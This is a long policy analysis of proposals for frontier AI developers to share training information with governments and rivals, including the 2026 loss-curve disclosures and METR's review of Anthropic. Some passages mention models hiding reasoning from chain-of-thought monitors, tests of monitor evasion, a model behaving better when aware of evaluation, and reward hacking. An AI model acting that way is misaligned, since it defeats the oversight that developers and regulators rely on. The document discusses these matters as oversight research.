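A year before the Seoul summit, three leading AI companies promised the UK government early access to their models. That week, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a response by Mulani and Whittlestone, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Under their plan, developers would give the government earlier warning by voluntarily sending "training run reports" to its Office for Artificial Intelligence, because early access to a finished model might not give officials enough time to prepare.

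Mulani and Whittlestone based the plan on three rounds of interviews with AI policy researchers, UK officials (including some at the competition authority) and staff at frontier developers. They don't report what each group said, so it is unclear how much the companies that would have to take part supported the idea.

A model would qualify if it passed some level of compute or general ability, which the proposal does not specify. On compute, the report would give the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how they are networked, where they are and who provides them. It would also give a full account of the model's capability tests and their results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and weapon design.

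Developers would ideally submit the first report at least a month before training. They would send updates during the run, another report at least a month before release, and a last one afterwards, each more complete than the one before. Every report would go to the same small team of one policy manager and two technical experts, who would pass recommendations to the rest of the government but would not share the unredacted reports. The developers and the team would also agree on rules for passing information on, similar to the Traffic Light Protocol, a system of labels used in cybersecurity to show how widely a recipient may share a message.

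The plan tries to prevent under-reporting by removing companies' reasons to hide information. A company that fears the consequences of a bad result may decide not to run the test, so Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how the government may use the information, and perhaps protection from liability. They also want companies to report to only one body, and warn that mandatory or duplicate requests could reduce the quality of what companies share. These are sensible ways to encourage a willing company, but the plan includes no way to detect an incomplete report.

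The UK government took up much of the GovAI plan in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023. The document recommended that, before training, developers tell the authorities the maximum compute they planned to use, where it was and who provided it, and use smaller models to show that the run would not be unacceptably risky. Developers would then send updates at each evaluation checkpoint. Unlike the GovAI plan, the document also suggested that officials could pass commercially sensitive information on to industry in aggregated or anonymised form. It described good practice but set up no office to receive the reports.

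A month later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that developers still lacked clear channels for sharing information with government. It suggested that the new institute could act as a "trusted intermediary", partly because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies tell one another. There is no public record of the institute or the Office for Artificial Intelligence running the pilot.

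Britain instead got early access to models, but that access has proved fragile. The renamed AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026. In a letter a month earlier, the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. The minister responsible has since said that the institute is testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

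Training run reports would depend on the same goodwill, and the British government is not the home government of any of these companies. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for a new regulator with legal powers during development as well as at release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

### Different reports for governments and rivals

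The first two proposals give rivals little or no information, so a company that could fix the same danger in its own model might never hear about it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, three of whose ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, proposes "differential disclosure", in which rivals receive some information but less than governments do.

Governments would receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques. Other developers and independent domain experts would instead receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, results of safety tests, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. The experts, who would come from universities and civil society, would also advise governments on what to ask for. They would need strong information security, since every additional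 recipient is another possible source of leaks.

The voluntary version withholds compute and architecture from competitors because developers would otherwise have good reason not to take part. They already risk their reputation by admitting to a problem, and sharing those details would add the risk that a competitor copies their methods. Competitors can still act on a warning without the details, as they can with the jailbreaks they exchange through the Forum. A government has more use for the compute figure, because it has to plan its own testing and decide which models need closer attention.

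The line is harder to draw in practice because alignment techniques, which make a model behave as its developer intends, can be both safeguards and trade secrets. Under the paper's appendix on biology, a developer would give its full list of biology-related training data only to governments, but would tell rivals whether it had left out papers on dual-use biology. Telling rivals this is useful for safety, but it also reveals part of how the developer trained its model.

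Reports that might damage the sender's reputation could be anonymised before going to other developers and experts. Governments with adequate security would still receive the sender's name, so officials could ask follow-up questions and notice if one company kept having the same problem.

Two incentives are meant to keep developers reporting. The first is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This discourages free-riding, but because any contribution qualifies, a company could share minor findings and withhold serious ones. The second is a collective commitment made in advance and backed by something like a bond. For example, each company might pay in $100 million and get back $20 million for each year of good-faith participation. A company that hid a dangerous result in the second year could lose the remaining $80 million only if someone found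 out.

The regulatory version offers stronger tools. The law could protect companies from liability arising from their reports, fund the agencies that read them, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which approved auditors could help detect. But the paper acknowledges that a company legally required to disclose its safety tests may run fewer of them.

The paper's largest gap is timing. It raises the questions of whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger a report, and whether governments should be told at different times from rivals, but leaves both open. It therefore details who sees what but hardly amounts to a plan for staged disclosure.

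### When one company's failed test stops the others

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. As Felstead (2026) describes it in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once told, pause work on similar models. Work resumes after the capability has been investigated, ways to make it safe have been found, and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

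The trigger is a failed test, so rivals learn nothing about a run that goes well. A reader's summary accompanying *Response to Coordinated Pausing*, a LessWrong post, lists four versions of the scheme:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Developers make no formal promises and respond to public pressure.
- **A pausing agreement.** They commit to the scheme in a contract with one another.
- **A mutual auditor.** They all hire the same outside auditor, which tests their models and can require a pause.
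- **Legal requirements.** The law requires both the tests and the pauses.

According to the summary, Alaga and Schuett prefer the last two because they would be most effective.

In the version with a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor. The auditor runs the tests itself, so a developer can't conceal a bad result, although it could still withhold a model or checkpoint from the auditor. This version could also reduce leakage. An auditor that already knows B's models can judge whether one of them resembles A's and tell B to pause it, without showing either company the other's technical details. However, one organisation would hold the secrets of every leading developer, and a single breach could expose them all.

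Felstead considers this arrangement easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement to pause, but still legally risky, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

*Response to Coordinated Pausing* doubts that the industry would keep a single auditor. Auditing is profitable, so competitors would enter the market, and developers would look for a respectable but lenient auditor. The auditors would then need agreements among themselves, and might compete by lowering their standards. An auditor that ordered a pause could also face expensive claims for lost profit.

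Events in 2026 weaken the first part of that objection. METR assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it. METR had technical access to each company's models, reviewed non-public information, and wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out a plan to repeat such assessments periodically. Four rivals have therefore let the same organisation examine them. However, METR's pilot produced reports rather than orders to stop work, so the companies had much less reason to look for a softer assessor.

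Pausing also changes the incentive to report. A company that admits to a dangerous result normally loses time to its rivals, but here the rivals stop too, so it loses less by being honest. However, a company that had fallen behind might gain by falsely reporting a dangerous result so that the leaders have to stop. Having an outside auditor run the tests would make this harder.

The reader who summarised the scheme questions why training should stop if nobody has deployed the model. OpenAI's September incident, in which a model still in training reached the internet through a faulty filter, is a fairly good answer. A thief could also steal an unfinished model.

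Companies might instead check one another directly. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating an agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour (The Information, cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). The deal would cover only commercially available models, so B could not have found the danger in A's checkpoint until A released the model.

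### Company A's run under each proposal

The table follows the invented run and assumes that A takes part fully and in good faith. It uses the version of coordinated pausing with a shared auditor.

| Proposal | Before the run starts on 1 March | After the discovery on 1 June | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A's government, and perhaps the public, learn the dates, compute, cluster, expected capabilities and testers | No set report | Whatever A publishes |
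| Mulani and Whittlestone | The UK team learns the compute, chips and location by 1 February | The UK team learns the test result in A's next update | Nothing |
| *Responsible Reporting* | Governments learn the compute, architecture and data, on no set date | Governments get a report with A's name; contributing rivals and experts get one that may omit it, on no set date | The dangerous ability and A's safeguards, but not its compute |
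| Coordinated pausing | No report required | The auditor learns of the danger when it tests the checkpoint, then notifies the other developers | That a model failed, and that similar work must pause |

Belfield's list gives early notice of the run and includes A's plan for monitoring the model during training, but it omits the most important information, which is what the monitoring finds. A might still tell its government under commitment VII, but the phrase "as appropriate" lets A decide whether to do so.

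Mulani and Whittlestone propose updates during the run but do not say how often. If A's reports were due on 1 June and 1 September, a discovery on 2 June could go unreported until training was over. A scheme with fixed dates therefore also needs a rule for urgent events, such as requiring a report within three days of a serious test result.

None of the four proposals guarantees that rivals learn both how large A's run is and what went wrong in it. This matters if C is about to start a run and wants to know when to look for the same danger. Coordinated pausing could hardly avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide which models count as "similar". *Response to Coordinated Pausing* calls measuring similarity probably the biggest obstacle apart from the tests themselves. Compute is an obvious starting point for measuring it, so an effective notice might have to reveal some of what *Responsible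 Reporting* withholds.

A warning may only need to give a range of compute. By 1 June, A has used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A government or auditor could tell the other developers to run a particular virology test on any checkpoint trained with more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. C would know when to start testing, but not how much compute A had used or planned to use. The threshold has to be lower than A's compute because a more efficient developer could reach the same ability with less. The government or auditor would also need to know A's compute already, which is a good reason to combine a report before training with a warning during it.

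### Can a report stay anonymous among four companies?

Suppose A's warning reaches B without A's name on it. B knows it did not write the warning, so the sender must be A, C or D. If C released a new model in May and has not started another run, and D's largest cluster is too small, B has identified A without any leak. Admitting more companies to the scheme would help very little. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, but only those that could have trained such a model by June would make A harder to identify.

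Much of the information B needs is easy to find. Developers sometimes announce when they will start a run, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Belfield points out that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, so the locations of such runs will become increasingly obvious. *Responsible Reporting* concedes that the choice of tests can also identify a developer, for instance if only one company uses a particular virology exam. If A paused its run, employees, suppliers and customers might notice the delay.

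Removing the tests, the date and the compute from the report would protect A better but leave B with little to act on. Waiting six months would also make A harder to identify, but by then B might have trained and released a model with the same ability.

With so few companies, anonymity is therefore unlikely to keep a determined rival from guessing who reported an unusually capable model. It still gives A some protection, because B's suspicion doesn't prove that A filed the report, and a journalist or plaintiff would find it harder to use a report without a name against A.

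A trusted third party could hide the source of the warning by leaving out the incident. It could send all four companies, including A, a set of new tests on the first of every month, whether or not anything had happened. The virology test would be one of twenty, and B would not know whether it came from a failed checkpoint, an academic paper or the third party's own staff. But the third party would have to hold a discovery made on 2 June until 1 July, and if it sent an extra set of tests in an emergency, everyone would know that something had gone wrong.

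## OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic publish pretraining figures

Within two weeks in late 2026, three developers published pretraining figures without waiting for a reporting scheme. OpenAI released its pretraining losses on 22 November, Microsoft added one figure measured on OpenAI's test, and Anthropic released its losses on 4 December.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in a blog post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for pretraining loss. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and the log-perplexity is the average loss over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

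With natural logarithms, which are the usual choice, each score corresponds to a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) for the correct token:

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
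| A range OpenAI has yet to reach | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

OpenAI measured these scores on a fixed snapshot of its internal code that it had held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5* reports that the company already preferred loss on its internal code to public benchmarks when it judged GPT-4.5, because training data drawn from much of the internet often includes the public test questions.

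Pachocki argues that loss stays informative for longer than other measures. GPT-2 could not have attempted most of today's benchmarks, and GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on those in use before it. Falling loss may also be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. But it doesn't show which abilities are coming, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which ones would appear at each loss value.

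The post admits other weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, and reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. Loss can never reach zero, because code contains arbitrary choices, such as variable names, that no model could fully predict, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Near that minimum, a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability, which would make it hard to space a series of limits sensibly. Researchers at Google DeepMind added that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

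### The proposed common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

If the first limit were 0.70, a developer whose best model scored 0.73 could start a new run, but as the loss neared 0.70 it would have to stop and show that it had met the milestone before continuing. A limit based on finished models could not stop a run partway, because the model would already exist. Pachocki did not propose a specific number or date. No other developer had agreed to the idea when he published it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

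The urgency comes from the prospect of AI improving its own pretraining. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI will produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He attributes OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

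OpenAI followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said developers should have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations, and said developers should pass the first threshold only if humans can still monitor the model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman described the plan as a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal.

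Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Publishing its own losses doesn't help OpenAI learn this unless rivals respond by publishing theirs.

### Microsoft's score on OpenAI's test

Microsoft was the first to respond. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. The model uses the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) as OpenAI's, so the two companies' numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman put it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given permission, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test "a special case".

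Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells its models, and the two had compared figures in private before. At a staff meeting in October, Suleyman said Microsoft had tested its new model against OpenAI's "privately and in confidence", and that the new model beat the one behind GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute. Business Insider obtained the remarks, and 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays them in detail. Microsoft's public claim in November was more modest than the private one, perhaps because readers could now compare the score with OpenAI's curve.

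The staff meeting is a small example of how information from a restricted comparison can leak without anyone stealing it. An executive used confidential knowledge of a partner's model to encourage his own staff, and the press had it within a day.

Even a ratio can give away a secret figure. Microsoft had published that its model has 80 billion active parameters. Suppose a rival learned that Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an invented number. The rival could estimate Microsoft's compute with the standard formula:

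6 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Multiplying by four gives about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's model, although OpenAI would have disclosed nothing about its compute.

### From loss per token to bits per byte

Most developers use their own tokenizers, so scores per token aren't directly comparable between companies. One tokenizer might treat "training_run" as a single token, while another splits it into three. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but a file contains fewer of them, so a model with longer tokens can have a worse average score per token and still predict the whole file better.

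Suleyman suggested that developers might instead report bits per byte, which spreads the loss over the underlying text. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, roughly one character of English or code. The conversion is:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, changes natural logarithms into bits. Take two invented models reading the same file of 42,000 bytes:

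| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Bytes per token | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Tokens in the file | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Total loss over the file | 9,600 | 9,300 |
| Bits per byte | 0.330 | 0.319 |

Model Y has a higher loss per token than model X but predicts the file better. A common limit of 0.85 per token would have stopped X but let Y keep training until its loss fell to 0.85.

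Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenizer but not in test text, so scores are comparable only when models are tested on the same text. A model trained mostly on code will do well on a test made of code, and may do worse than its rivals on medical papers. Pachocki makes a similar point about his own figures, that the ability to predict code is a weak indicator of how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were.

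### Who could hold a common test

The text of a common test has to stay secret. If it reaches the training data, a model can memorise passages and appear better than it is. A limit on loss gives a developer near the limit the opposite incentive, to make its model look worse. A developer that knew the text could train its model to predict those passages badly without harming the model's other abilities.

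*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI developer Magic, shows that a private test can compare models from different companies. Magic scored several base models in bits per byte on private code repositories and reported that its model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic didn't need other developers' help because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private text. Testing a closed model requires either sending the text to the model's developer or giving the model to whoever holds the text.

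OpenAI is a poor choice to hold a test for the whole industry. Its rivals would have to trust its scoring, and it would have to show them its internal code. A trusted third party, such as the planned Standards Authority or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a better fit. It could collect unpublished code and prose written after the models' training data ended, then score each model inside the developer's own secure systems, so that the weights stayed there. Since a developer might keep a copy of the text, the third party would need new text for every round. It would also have to score some older models again on the new text, or nobody could tell whether a lower loss meant a better model or an easier test.

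### Anthropic's curve and Toby Ord's doubt

Anthropic came under pressure to reply. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would follow OpenAI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. thezvi, who collected these reactions, called on Anthropic and Google to publish too, and argued that trends within one company's models would be useful even if the companies' figures could not be compared with each other.

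Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists the values:

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
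| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The gap between Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore does not mean that Anthropic is far ahead. Units alone could explain much of the difference, since OpenAI's 0.732 would be 0.302 bits per byte at 3.5 bytes per token.

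On OpenAI's curve, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then fell steeply. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that this shape was an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

A change of tokenizer could produce part of the effect. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 10% more bytes, a model that predicted text exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 1.00 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would then hide a real improvement of almost 10%. The tokenizer change would make the flat stretch misleading, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

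Anthropic's curve is some evidence that the fall is real, because it also steepens in 2026 and comes from different models and a different test. It is not conclusive, because both companies' tests may share a flaw. For instance, recent code may contain passages written by AI models, which similar models could easily predict.

### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, chiefly because it does not register what reinforcement learning adds. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

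| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's test) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. METR also found a looser link between loss and capability in more recent data. Its 24 November analysis, summarised by 机器之心, estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

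A limit based on loss alone fails in these cases, but Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements" and had listed the same weakness himself. The two scientists differ mainly over which measure should come first. Loss is available during pretraining, before reinforcement learning, while the capability score requires a nearly finished model.

Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss. A run normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers the loss. A developer could raise its reported loss by altering that schedule, adding other training objectives, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this would necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To score badly on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. This is a strong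 argument, but a company that distorted its reported loss would presumably still want an accurate figure for its own forecasts, and an auditor could ask to see it.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want. He cites automated misalignment scores for four models that went through post-training together. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the scores, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

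Four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also, as Kaplan acknowledges, the model most aware that it was being evaluated, and it may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which hides it from monitors. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

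He would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

- a capability index applied after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved
- outside evaluators placed inside the companies, to which OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable

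Some of these results are less suitable for publication than a loss curve. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help others defeat the same monitors, so it would need a restricted audience even if every company published its loss curves.

### Compute below the legal threshold

Kaplan also explained how Anthropic had kept most of its 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP. He argues that recent gains have come more from better algorithms than from larger runs, and that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use a lot of it.

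If Kaplan is right, a reporting scheme triggered by the compute of a single run would miss some of the most capable models. New York's frontier AI law uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as California's, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A lower threshold would cover more runs for now, but it too would miss some of the most capable models as efficiency improved. In its statement, Anthropic also does not specify whether its totals include any larger model that generated training data.

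### Did the companies need a restricted exchange?

The three companies shared trends without a confidential reporting system. OpenAI published first, acknowledging a downside to doing so, and Microsoft and Anthropic responded within 12 days. Publishing also meant that the companies did not have to choose whom to trust with the figures, and it let outsiders such as Ord examine them. A company may publish valuable data if it expects to gain more from common limits or goodwill. OpenAI's release therefore does not prove that such data cannot be very commercially sensitive, although Nathan Calvin argued that it does in comments quoted by thezvi.

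Rivals did learn useful information from the figures. Anthropic's unreleased August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November, so competitors could infer that Anthropic's public models run roughly three months behind its internal ones in pretraining. The unreleased November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so competitors also know roughly how large an improvement to prepare for. OpenAI revealed less about its next model, giving its loss but no capability score.

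The companies withheld most of the information that would help a rival copy them. OpenAI's post gives no training compute, model sizes or training data. Microsoft published one score and no trend. Anthropic's only compute figure was the 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling. None of the three published its test text or the planned size of its next run.

Start dates remain equally hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the run it postponed to January, or will see the run begin. The author still believes that something did move, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

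A restricted exchange would have helped most by making the developers' figures easier to compare. Only OpenAI's and Microsoft's losses can be compared directly, because a private relationship gave one company access to the other's test. Common limits would require a similar arrangement among all the leading developers. They would not need to share exact scores, since a third party could hold the test and tell the group only that a company had come within a set distance of a limit or had crossed it.

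Kaplan wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary written by AI for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Neither company has announced a channel for sharing data or said which figures it would share. Until they do, each company decides when to publish again, and one whose progress had stalled or suddenly accelerated could stay silent.

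## METR's confidential access to Anthropic's training data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR studied internal data that Anthropic does not share with rivals or the public, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. They published their conclusions on 5 November. This is the fullest recent test of having a trusted third party receive a frontier developer's training figures in confidence and publish its assessment of them.

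METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although developers give it free use of their models.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data at length. It included:

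- test scores of unreleased models
- historical figures on how strong and how efficient Anthropic's models were in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas of work
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- lines of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys
- about 15 interviews with key employees

METR also saw forecasts for a future model. All this goes well beyond the facts about a single run that Belfield or Mulani and Whittlestone would collect, because METR was studying the company's whole research effort. Anthropic still withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR, which helped but also meant that METR worked partly from figures the company's own staff had put together.

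METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the public version. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR explains these rights in a text that uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

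Because METR had the right to describe the redactions, readers can tell whether a report included its main evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed its assessment of four developers earlier in the year, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, however, METR stated that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was removed.

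### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The best-documented support comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year of work produces as much progress as about 23 months did before (interval 18 to 34 months).

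Confidential scores from unreleased models changed this result, with the newest raising the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The scores also rule out the explanation that capability jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept improving at its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue for that explanation.

METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explains most of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. An official who received only Anthropic's compute totals would therefore probably have missed the acceleration, even if the company had reported them honestly.

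Staff estimated much larger gains for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Both this and a twofold gain for the company could be true if AI helps most with work that was not holding research back. People also misjudge their own productivity, and METR called these answers hard to interpret.

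METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in its latest view. A third party that received one form per training run might never have learned enough to revise its first view.

The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if recent increases in some growth rates continue. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's team disagreed about the evidence.

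### When a company describes itself

Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August, and also wrote a private version. METR read both, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", Boston 25 News reported.

A company can understate something without saying anything false, by relying on an insensitive measure, leaving out its newest models, or choosing the cautious reading of an ambiguous result. METR (2026) had criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report in May. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence.

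METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from 20 October, found a similar gap on another subject. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but examples missing from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has incentives both to understate and to overstate its progress. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had already crossed, according to thezvi. A company near such a threshold has a reason to favor a low estimate when a measurement is uncertain. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. It invited the assessors who found the understatement and gave them the data, which is some evidence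 against deliberate concealment.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had conceded in September that although the company's reports ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR could detect the understatement only because it saw the private version of the report and the underlying data.

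### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If other developers used the evidence to speed up, publishing it would increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

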